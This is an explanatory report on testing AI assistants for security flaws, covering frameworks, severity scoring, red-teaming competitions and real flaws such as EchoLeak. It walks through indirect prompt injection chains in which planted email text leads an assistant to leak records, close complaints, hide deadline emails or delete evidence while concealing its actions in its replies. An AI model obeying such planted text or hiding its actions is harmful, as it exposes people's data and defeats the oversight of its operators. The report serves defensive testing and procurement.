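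*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) shows how to draw such chains as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top, using the example of a clinical system built on a language model. In the prompt injection branch, the attacker must first gain control of a channel that feeds the model, then deliver the instructions directly or indirectly. For the council's assistant, the first step takes no effort because anyone can write to the inbox.

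### Proof of impact

The testers now have to prove that the attack does what they think it does. They send the same email without the planted text and confirm that the assistant behaves normally. Then they repeat the attack under fixed conditions and count how often it succeeds. For example, an invented resident's address and case notes might reach the testers' outside mailbox in 6 of 30 attempts. They also try a different name to see whether an attacker can choose whose data to steal. They don't need to extract the whole database to show this.

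For each attempt, the testers save the versions of the model and its instructions, the documents it fetched, its tool permissions, the tools it called, and its output, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend for such a test. A retest can then use the same conditions.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against reporting that "the model was fooled". The buyer learns very little from such a finding. A useful one describes the attacker's means and route, the system's behaviour, and the security objective that was broken. Here it might read: "An outsider with only an email address can obtain a named resident's address and case notes in about one attempt in five, without a clerk seeing the message."

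### Seriousness and the recommended fix

The severity of a finding depends on reach, required access, reliability and consequence. Reach is how many people, records or systems the attack can affect, which here is every resident with a file. The required access is an email address. Reliability is low, since the attack fails four times out of five, but the attacker can easily send another email. The consequence depends on what is in the file. A leaked address is an annoyance for most residents but could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

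These four qualities interact. An attack's low reliability offers little protection when the attacker can easily retry and nobody notices the failures, but it offers a lot when the first failure sets off an alarm. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly argue that a rare failure may be unacceptable in a system with wide authority, while a frequent one may be minor if a later safeguard reliably catches it.

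The vendor can apply fixes at several points along the attack's path. Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort fixes into four layers: the computing resources, the inputs an attacker can influence, the model's behaviour, and the objective itself. The vendor could narrow the search account's permissions, filter incoming mail, check the assistant's proposed actions, or require a clerk's approval before any message containing personal data goes out.

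The testers should say which of these fixes close the route and which, like a better filter, only make the attack harder. If the vendor replaces the free-text sentence in the acknowledgement with fixed wording, no record can leave that way, whatever the model does. The testers would recommend the fixed wording first and the narrower permissions soon after, because the broad search account could be used in another attack.

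### From breaking in to changing behaviour

Nobody in this attack stole a password or ran a program on the council's servers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore argue that penetration testers need a wider idea of success, and they define penetration as having occurred when "an adversary can feasibly make the system act against its operational purpose". In ordinary software, an attacker who controls the accounts, files or processes usually controls what the system does, because programmers wrote its behaviour into them. With a learned model, an attacker can change what the system does through inputs it was built to accept.

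Any conventional tester would report the leaked record, because it involves stolen personal data. Suppose instead that a tenant complains to the council about broken heating. Her landlord sends an email with planted text that causes the assistant to mark the complaint as resolved, although she still has no heating. No data has leaked, and the assistant has used only its legitimate permission to update complaints. A tester who looks only for unauthorised access might not report this.

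This is a penetration under the wider definition if the council had set an objective such as "no outsider can get a complaint closed without a clerk's decision". The definition excludes mistakes that involve no attacker, such as closing the complaint after misreading the tenant's sarcasm. If the landlord's text changes the wording of a summary but the complaint stays open, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call it a "behavioral susceptibility", which may deserve monitoring or further tests. They also have a category for attacks that work only under certain settings.

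The change is smaller than it may sound, because security specialists have long counted unauthorised changes to information as a loss of integrity, and the status of a complaint is information. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already connected attacks on models with the traditional aims of security, and present their definition as an extension.

The definition is useful mainly because it changes what the two sides agree on before the test. They have to specify in the rules of engagement whether testers may plant text in documents, create false complaints or trigger the assistant's tools. Otherwise, the testers might test only the servers.

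One weakness of the definition is that it depends on written objectives, so a vendor that writes fewer of them has fewer ways to fail. The threshold is also vague, since an attacker must succeed "reliably enough". Allahbakhsh and colleagues support their case with a worked example about an alert-sorting assistant, not with results from tests of real products.

### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

A tester who has to think up attacks on an unfamiliar product can start from a published collection, such as OWASP's AI Testing Guide. The project's public files contain 32 test cases in four layers. OWASP released version 1 in November 2025 and still classes the guide as an "incubator" project.

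| Layer | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on what agents do |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, working out whether a person's data was used in training |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering in the supply chain, exhausted resources, plugins that exceed their boundaries |
| Data | 5 | Exposed training data, data theft during use, consent |

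A vendor may advertise 44 test cases. The developer mastepanoski's summary in *owasp-ai-testing* gives that number, but the numbered cases it lists add up to 32.

Each case follows the same four steps, according to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*. The tester defines an objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. The case closest to the council's problem is AITG-APP-02, on indirect prompt injection. In mastepanoski's summary, it tests whether malicious content in outside sources, such as emails and web pages, can manipulate the system. The tester places instructions in material the system will read, including less visible places such as a document's metadata, and also tries multi-step attacks.

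The tester then looks for signs of failure, such as the system following the planted instructions, behaving differently after reading the material, or sending data out. Suggested remedies include keeping outside content separate from the system's instructions, checking where content came from, and giving the model only the permissions it needs.

For the council, she would send the assistant a normal email and a version with a harmless planted instruction, several times each, and compare the results. The assistant fails if it obeys the instruction. But the test would count the same failure whether the assistant had added an odd word to a draft or sent a resident's file to a stranger, so she needs the council's objective to tell these apart.

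The OWASP guide also includes cases on bias, invented facts, users' over-reliance on AI and the quality of explanations, because it aims at trustworthiness in general, not just security. These may matter a great deal to the council, but a tester who works through all 32 cases will spend part of a security budget on them. Conventional penetration testing still needs its own plan, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a sister project, leaves it to existing resources. Buyers may also come across a separate GenAI Red Teaming Guide, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Red Teaming* page divides into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of behaviour in use.

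### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue divides what attackers do into tactics (their goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data) and techniques (how they achieve those goals), and links techniques to real incidents and to demonstrations by researchers.

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that covers ATLAS techniques, has an example for indirect prompt injection. The entry, dated June 2025 and labelled an exercise, describes how Backslash Security attacked Cursor, a programming tool. Its researchers built an add-on that fetched web pages. They showed that text planted in those pages could reach Cursor's model through the add-on and might lead it to run malicious commands. The council's testers could borrow the idea and ask whether their assistant opens links in emails. If the vendor objects that nobody would attack a product like that, the testers can cite this case.

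ATLAS also gives each technique an identifier, so the council can see whether two reports with different wording describe the same kind of attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that ATLAS doesn't define what counts as a successful attack against a particular organisation.

Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco, rate ATLAS "No" and OWASP's lists "Partial" for coverage of systems with several agents or tools. They rate their own framework "Yes" on every row of the same table. The rating for ATLAS looks too harsh, at least now, because the Cursor exercise involved such a system.

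### How a guide turns into a checklist

Both collections can become another checklist. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes OWASP's material as a "field manual" and recommends matching each risk to tests that run automatically when developers change the software. Jannawar's university thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, turns OWASP's ten main risks for language models into repeatable tests. This kind of automation helps detect when an old flaw comes back.

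A test that covers 32 boxes in ten days is much less likely to find the council's chain. The tester has about two and a half hours per box. Under indirect prompt injection, she records that the assistant sometimes follows instructions in planted text, but that a clerk checks the drafts. Under plugin boundaries, she records that the search tool works as configured. Under data theft during use, she records that she asked for a record directly and the assistant refused. She has filled in all three boxes honestly, but the record can still get out.

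Testers can avoid this by writing their own hypotheses first and then using the collections to look for ideas they missed. They can also leave out cases that don't apply and explain why. A report in which every case received equal attention suggests that the testers planned their time around the list rather than the council's objective.

### Scoring one finding in two systems

Most reports score the severity of each finding to help organisations decide which to fix first. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user must do something, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 exists, but *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes version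 3.1 as still the standard in research and vulnerability databases.

The council's leak works over the internet, without an account and without any action by a clerk. If the testers rate the complexity low and the loss of confidentiality high, the version 3.1 score is 7.5, or "high". Another scorer with the same evidence might rate the complexity high because the attack fails four times out of five, which lowers the score to 5.9, or "medium". If she also rates the loss of confidentiality low, because each email reveals only one person's details, the score is 3.7, or "low".

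CVSS has no field for a success rate, and it rates impact only as none, low or high. It fits the landlord's attack even worse, because a small loss of integrity, with the other metrics unchanged, scores 5.3 whether the assistant closed a complaint about a noisy bin lorry or one about a frail tenant's heating.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for what an agent can do with a flaw. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. In one of its example attacks, which closely resembles the council's, an emailed instruction makes an agent search an inbox for sensitive information, reply with it, and delete the original email to hide the attack.

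The calculation starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, which is 8.7 for the severe reading of the council's leak. The scorer then rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. The council's assistant might get 1 for relying on natural language and 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, awareness of context, unpredictability and opacity. It would get 0 for lasting memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification, for a total of 3.5 out of 10. *AI Security*, a page by the security vendor Spektion, explains that the final score combines the CVSS score and the agent rating with a threat multiplier and a factor for existing safeguards.

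| Quality of the finding | CVSS 3.1 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Required access | Clear: internet, no account, no user action | Comes from the CVSS score |
| Reliability | Only "low" or "high" complexity | Rates how much the agent varies, not how often this attack works |
| Reach | Partly, through the impact and scope ratings | Adds the agent's tools and autonomy |
| Consequence | None, low or high for each kind of harm | Mostly comes from the CVSS score |

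AIVSS is most useful for comparing the same flaw in two products, such as one assistant that can only draft emails and another that can also send them. It is less useful for ranking flaws within one product, because its ten factors describe the agent, which is the same for every flaw. Any dispute about the underlying CVSS score also applies to the AIVSS score. AIVSS is poorly suited to AI that isn't an agent. A fraud detector that an attacker can reliably evade would get 0 for most of the factors, although the losses could be large.

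The choice of scoring system can greatly affect how severe a vulnerability appears. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compared CVSS 3.1 with an older OWASP risk rating on the same threats to language-model systems. OWASP's method rated six of them critical, while CVSS rated none critical. Most forms of jailbreak also received the same severity, so the score couldn't be used to prioritize among them. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" for agents, prompt injection flaws averaged only 3.57 under CVSS 4.0, and data exposure flaws averaged 1.84. *SkillVetBench* attributes the low score for data exposure to CVSS being unable to model instructions that lead an agent to leak data. That may be right, but it was a language model acting as judge that rated the flaws as more serious, so the disagreement alone doesn't show whether CVSS or the judge was wrong.

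The council should therefore ask for both the score and the answers behind it. If the report gives "7.5, assuming low complexity and high loss of confidentiality; 6 of 30 attempts succeeded", the council can change any assumption it disagrees with and recalculate the score.

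## What does each kind of testing find and miss?

Testing a product against a fixed list of known attacks shows whether those attacks still work on it. It shows much less about how the product would fare against an attacker who studies it and writes new attacks. Several studies since 2025 have measured this difference, but none of them counted real break-ins. The best available figures on real break-ins come from British insurance claims, and they concern compliance with rules for ordinary IT.

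### Known attacks and new ones

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a small experiment in attacking an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The institute's staff used the AgentDojo benchmark and counted an attack as a success if the agent carried out the planted task.

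The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then asked their red teamers to write new attacks tailored to this model. The red teamers practised on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and their best attack worked 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back for the final score. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, even though the red teamers hadn't written them for those settings.

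The 11% was a correct measurement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks better than the previous version did, and a buyer comparing the two on AgentDojo would have seen an improvement. But the buyer would have been badly wrong to conclude that roughly one attack in nine gets through.

CAISI also compared success rates across five tasks that ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent ran a malicious program far more often than it stole the files. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. (A later section explains how to calculate the effect of repeated attempts.) The study covers one model from October 2024 in simulated settings, so its percentages don't apply to a product on sale today.

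*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences gave the model extra instructions, and others trained it on known attacks, filtered its inputs, or relied on a check that attackers weren't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

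For one defence built into a model by training, the attack success rate rose from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% on adaptive ones. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. Secrecy helped a little, since a defence that depended on a hidden check failed 76% of the time against attackers who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against those who did.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when testing filters, showed them the filter's confidence score for each attempt. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all and did not measure the resources a real attacker would need. They also used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking the defences by these results. They still think filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. For the council, a 2% success rate on known attacks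 is fair evidence about a bored resident who copies an attack from a website, but very weak evidence about someone who wants a particular person's file and has a month to work on it.

### The same gap in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then, but the choice of attacker still greatly affects the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for its model Claude Fable 5.1, reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan, which makes Shade and sells AI security testing, gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on.

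| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra checks on incoming text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A buyer who saw only the earlier attacker's results would have preferred Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, but Opus 5 did worst of the four against the stronger attacker. The extra checks, which inspect what the agent reads before it acts, clearly help. But even with them on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

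The Fable 5.1 results show how testing one model can miss failures in the whole system a buyer would use. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without extra checks, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks in those requests may have been weaker, since the filter chose which requests to pass on. Even so, a test that counted only Fable 5.1's own answers would have reported an attack success rate of zero for a product that failed more than half the time.

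Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's conditions highly permissive, which seems fair. Gray Swan trained that attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually can't practise on the target, and 200 failures might attract attention. If the vendor sells the same assistant to the public, the council's attacker could get closer to those conditions by buying a copy and practising on it.

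Anthropic also reports no successful attacks in 110 web-browsing scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. That is a good result, but the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This makes the test closer to one with a fixed list of attacks, so the result warrants the same caution as the 11% in CAISI's study.

### Public competitions

A competition brings in far more attackers than any buyer could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The organisers invented 44 scenarios, including one in which a medical assistant must not reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

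Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The organisers report an average of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain several attempts. Both figures are valid and a vendor could quote either, so a buyer needs to know what the testers counted.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks 5.7%. This is a concern for the council's assistant, whose job is to read messages from strangers. A vendor who tests only the chat window is probably testing the part of the product that resists attacks better.

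Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt at each, the attacks caused between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting without them would do worse.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition with a harder task. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. A tester who reads only the agent's replies would miss this attack too.

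The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that no choice of model solves the problem, because attackers broke every model, but that the models differed sharply enough for such comparisons to help someone choose.

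Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. Their attackers could read the conversation before the attack and knew which harmful action to aim for. A stranger emailing the council would have neither advantage, but could read the agent's answer and follow up with a second message, which the attackers could not do. The attackers also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

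Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. The attackers may still have had new ideas when it ended, or they may have kept reusing a few good ones, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Both are probably true to some extent. One family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks also carried over from strong models to weak ones. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, which is much less resistant to attacks, never worked on Opus 4.5. If the council's vendor switches to a cheaper model, attacks that barely worked before may start working well.

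### One model, several success rates

A single attack success rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the organisers counted. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

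On a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A salesperson could honestly cite 0.5% and a critic 63% for the same model.

Newer models do better on lists of this kind. Anthropic's system card includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks from the competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

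Those rates exclude models that recent competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tend to succeed more often against the model they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the models in the table faced only attacks designed for other models. The other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Fable 5.1 resists these known attacks better than rival models, but the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the same product.

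Even this much information is unusual. In mid-2026, VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what four large developers published. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent work, with repeated attempts for some. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent work, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. If five vendors bid for the council's contract with products built on different models, the council probably won't be able to compare the products using the developers' reports.

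A large number of failed attacks can also reassure people too much. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog that often covers prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts on an AI assistant all failed. Nobody knows how many of those attempts came from skilled attackers. Willison thinks developers' efforts to train models to resist prompt injection are working, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

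The competitions now recur every few months. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also announces a three-week bug bounty on agents as companies ship them, including the software around the model. Reflection calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but it is a co-sponsor and has an interest in promoting it. Testing shipped agents is still useful for buyers, because the earlier contests used invented scenarios and couldn't find mistakes in real products.

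### Tests of real products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is the broadest published account of such testing. It describes how Microsoft's in-house red team tested more than 100 of the company's products. The team imitates real attacks on the whole system and doesn't treat the model's benchmark score as a substitute.

In one of its cases, the testers found that a product that used AI to process videos contained an outdated video component, which an attacker could use to make Microsoft's server send requests of the attacker's choosing. No benchmark of the model would find this flaw, but a cheap vulnerability scan might well, because the flaw was already known. The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which agrees with the phishing examples in NIST's catalogue.

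The account is limited as evidence because Microsoft tested its own products and chose which cases to publish. Microsoft also doesn't report the number of serious vulnerabilities per product, or how many turned up later in products the team had already tested. Hardly anyone publishes that second number, which would show a buyer how much a good red team misses.

In 2025 Aim Security, an outside security company, discovered EchoLeak, a serious flaw in a product already on sale. It let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack, which works without an employee clicking on anything. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. Copilot reads the email while helping an employee and follows the instructions, collecting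 other data the employee can see and putting it into a request that reaches the attacker.

Like the attack on the council's assistant, this one combines a stranger's message, broad access to internal data, and a way to send data out without a human check. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, explains that the attack also had to get past several safeguards, including a filter meant to catch injected instructions. If an assessor had asked Microsoft whether Copilot had such a filter, the truthful answer would have been yes, even though the attack could get past it.

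Scorers again disagreed about the severity of a leak, with Microsoft giving this one 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database giving it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use of it against customers. Because Copilot is a hosted service, Microsoft could protect everyone at once, but customers could not easily have tested the fix against the old version, which no longer existed.

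EchoLeak shows that safeguards can operate without stopping an attack that combines several weaknesses. It doesn't prove that a certified AI product failed, because it isn't clear which certifications covered Copilot at the time. Auditors certify Microsoft's cloud by lists of services that change from one audit to the next, so a certificate with Microsoft's name on it doesn't show that Copilot was covered.

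*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case too, an email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send it out. Copilot would have passed a retest that checked only whether the old link trick still worked, even though an attacker could still achieve the same goal another way.

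*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's network logs might not have shown the theft. A penetration test that relied on the customer's monitoring could therefore have recorded a successful attack as a failure.

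People know about both cases partly because the adversarial research succeeded. Teams that spend three weeks testing a product and find nothing seldom write it up, so famous cases don't show how often a typical test finds a serious vulnerability.

### What attackers don't look at

Adversarial tests are too short to fully show some failures that develop over months. Suppose the council's vendor later lets the assistant learn from clerks' corrections. Somebody could send slightly misleading complaints for six months until the assistant begins to sort complaints wrongly. A two-week test can check whether this attack is possible, but it will rarely show the whole effect. Slow failures can also begin without an attacker. The council may connect another database every few months, for a good reason each time, until a leak that would once have exposed only bin collection dates exposes child protection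 notes.

Testers who attack a system can also easily miss weak processes. If they steal a record on a Tuesday, they may never find out whether anyone reads the security alerts at weekends. Compliance assessors ask routine questions of this kind.

Testing also misses problems in any part of the product that nobody attacked. If the testers spend all their time on email, a clean report provides no evidence about the form where residents upload photographs. The report's summary will probably refer to the product by its full name, and a manager who reads only the summary will assume that the testers attacked all of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed real exercises and the research literature and concluded that red teaming is useful within a wider set of evaluations, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

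Tests can also go wrong for technical reasons. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs for Anthropic were labelled as having the models' reasoning switched off when it was on. It corrected the results, and the setting makes a large difference for some models. Many tests use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be fooled. They checked all the attacks in their study by hand. A buyer can't do this for every finding, but can ask to see a few attempts in full, including some that the testers counted as failures.

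### Compliance and real incidents

Figures exist on what happened to organisations after compliance checks, but not after adversarial testing. The best known come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. Organisations fill in a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on checks.

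In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. Clark also said "we can now prove that" the scheme helps security.

The figure doesn't prove that. Certified organisations are a small group that mostly chose to take part. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. A company that gets certified probably has somebody who cares about security and who might have installed the updates anyway. The two groups may also differ in size and industry, and the minister didn't mention any adjustment for this in the speech.

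Free insurance may also make the scheme look more effective than it is. Many certification providers include cyber insurance with the certificate at no extra charge, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). A business that didn't seek out a policy may forget it has one. If it is attacked and doesn't claim, it still counts as a success for the scheme.

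An earlier figure has a better comparison group. CyberSmart, which sells certification, cites a 2023 review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy but no certificate. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes differences in coverage, but the certified ones may have been more careful to begin with.

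The government also commissioned an independent evaluation. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the page that summarises the evaluation, reports that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards. Clark's speech quotes one of the findings, that 82% of certified organisations were confident that the controls protect them against common threats. This is useful to know, but organisations that have just paid for a certificate are not neutral judges of how well the controls work.

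St James's Place, a wealth management firm, required the businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* report a fall of around 80% in security incidents since then. Because of the requirement, the certified group was not limited to careful businesses that chose certification. But there is no comparison with similar businesses over the same period, and the firm may have made other improvements as well. Companies also tend to introduce such rules after a bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

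The British figures make it likely that basic controls prevent many ordinary incidents, though probably fewer than the 92% suggests. Many attackers look for any organisation with an old, unpatched flaw and skip those without one. The five controls would protect the council's servers and its clerks' laptops from such attackers, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from obeying an instruction in an email.

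There appears to be no published study linking certificates, penetration tests or red teaming of AI products to later incidents. The competitions and experiments show how often attacks succeed under test conditions, but nobody has followed tested and untested products to see which had more incidents. Gekker and colleagues, who criticised compliance as box-ticking, were still calling for such research in 2026.

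An insurer could do it by recording which AI tests its customers bought and comparing their claims over several years. A large public buyer could require tests for some purchases a year earlier than for others, which would remove much of the self-selection. Both would still need to count incidents reliably, which is difficult because the victim of an attack like ShadowLeak might never learn that anything was taken.

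## Which parts of the product should the test cover?

A test should cover every part of the product that an attacker could use to cause an outcome the buyer can't accept, including parts that other companies own. No standard lists these parts, because they depend on what the buyer connects the product to.

Suppose an American hospital is buying an assistant for its referrals office. The assistant reads a shared inbox, searches patients' documents, and can send messages to patients, other clinics and staff. The vendor built the assistant around a language model it rents through a cloud company. A contractor, called an integrator, will connect the assistant to the hospital's records.

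### Drawing the scope from the deployment

The hospital first asks what the worst outcome would be for its particular use of AI. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide by a firm that sells such tests, suggests starting with this question. It says most customers first explain that they want a test because somebody asked for a report. The hospital names three outcomes: a stranger could obtain a patient's documents, a patient could receive a false message (such as an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner), or an urgent referral could wait for weeks because the assistant told staff it was routine.

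Next, the hospital lists all the text that reaches the model and asks who could have written each piece. Anyone can write an email, including its subject line, sender's name and any attachments. Other clinics, insurers and patients wrote many of the patient documents in the hospital's own store, so these can also contain malicious instructions. An instruction hidden in a scanned letter could remain there for months until a clerk asks the assistant about that patient. When Microsoft monitors Copilot, it flags injections typed by users separately from those in malicious files on SharePoint, its document-sharing service.

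The third list covers what the model can do. For each tool, the hospital notes whose permissions it uses, how many records it can reach, and whether a person approves the action. The search tool changes nothing, but an attacker could use it to gather data for a theft. The staff screen may also count as a tool. If it loads images from web addresses that the model writes, an attacker could get the model to put a patient's details in one, and the clerk's browser would send them out.

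The testers can then pair each route with each action. Five routes (email text, attachments, stored documents, clerks' questions and the vendor's instructions) and three actions (search, send and display) make 15 pairs. The testers ask whether each pair, alone or with another, could lead to one of the three outcomes, and record why they drop any pair from the test.

Finally, the hospital records who can change each part, fix it and authorise a test of it. This step often reveals a part without an owner. In this example, nobody can say who decides which files the search tool's account may open.

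The hospital can compare its lists with a threat model published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for an office assistant that can read and send email and has access to private company data. The attackers know something about the system and hide instructions in emails to make the assistant send them that data. This closely matches the hospital's first outcome. But CSET's example is about stolen data, so if the hospital copied it unchanged, it would miss the false message about the blood thinner.

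### What a test of one layer misses

The cheapest test is to attack the bare model through a chat window. The result could be too pessimistic, because the vendor's filters might stop attacks that work on the model alone. It could also be too optimistic, because the product adds an inbox through which strangers can reach the model, patient data worth stealing, and a way to send that data out. The product may also pass some requests to a second model, as happened in the Claude Fable 5.1 tests.

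Many security firms would be more inclined to run conventional tests on the web application around the model. These tests are still necessary, and Schellman points out that ordinary web flaws remain after a company adds AI to an application. But they would miss an attacker who steals a file without breaking into anything, as with the council's assistant.

Some flaws, such as the image trick, appear only when both layers run together. Someone testing only the model sees it write an odd web address, which does nothing in a chat window, while someone testing only the screen enters ordinary text and sees it display correctly. Google's guidance on deploying AI securely lists prompt injection as an attack on the model and insecure connected systems as a compromise of the application, but an attacker after the hospital's documents would use both.

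### Who should test what

| Party | What it controls | What it should test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, often the service that runs the model | Each version's resistance to attack, and the service itself |
| Application vendor | Standing instructions, filters, tools, screens | The whole application, with hostile text everywhere it accepts text |
| Integrator | Connections to the inbox and records, and the accounts they use | What each connection allows when the assistant makes a hostile request |
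| Buyer | Staff accounts, choice of data, approval rules | The finished system, from a stranger's email to the outgoing message |

The cloud company is a fifth party. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Model developers divide responsibility similarly. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. That customer would be the vendor, since the hospital has not signed the agreement.

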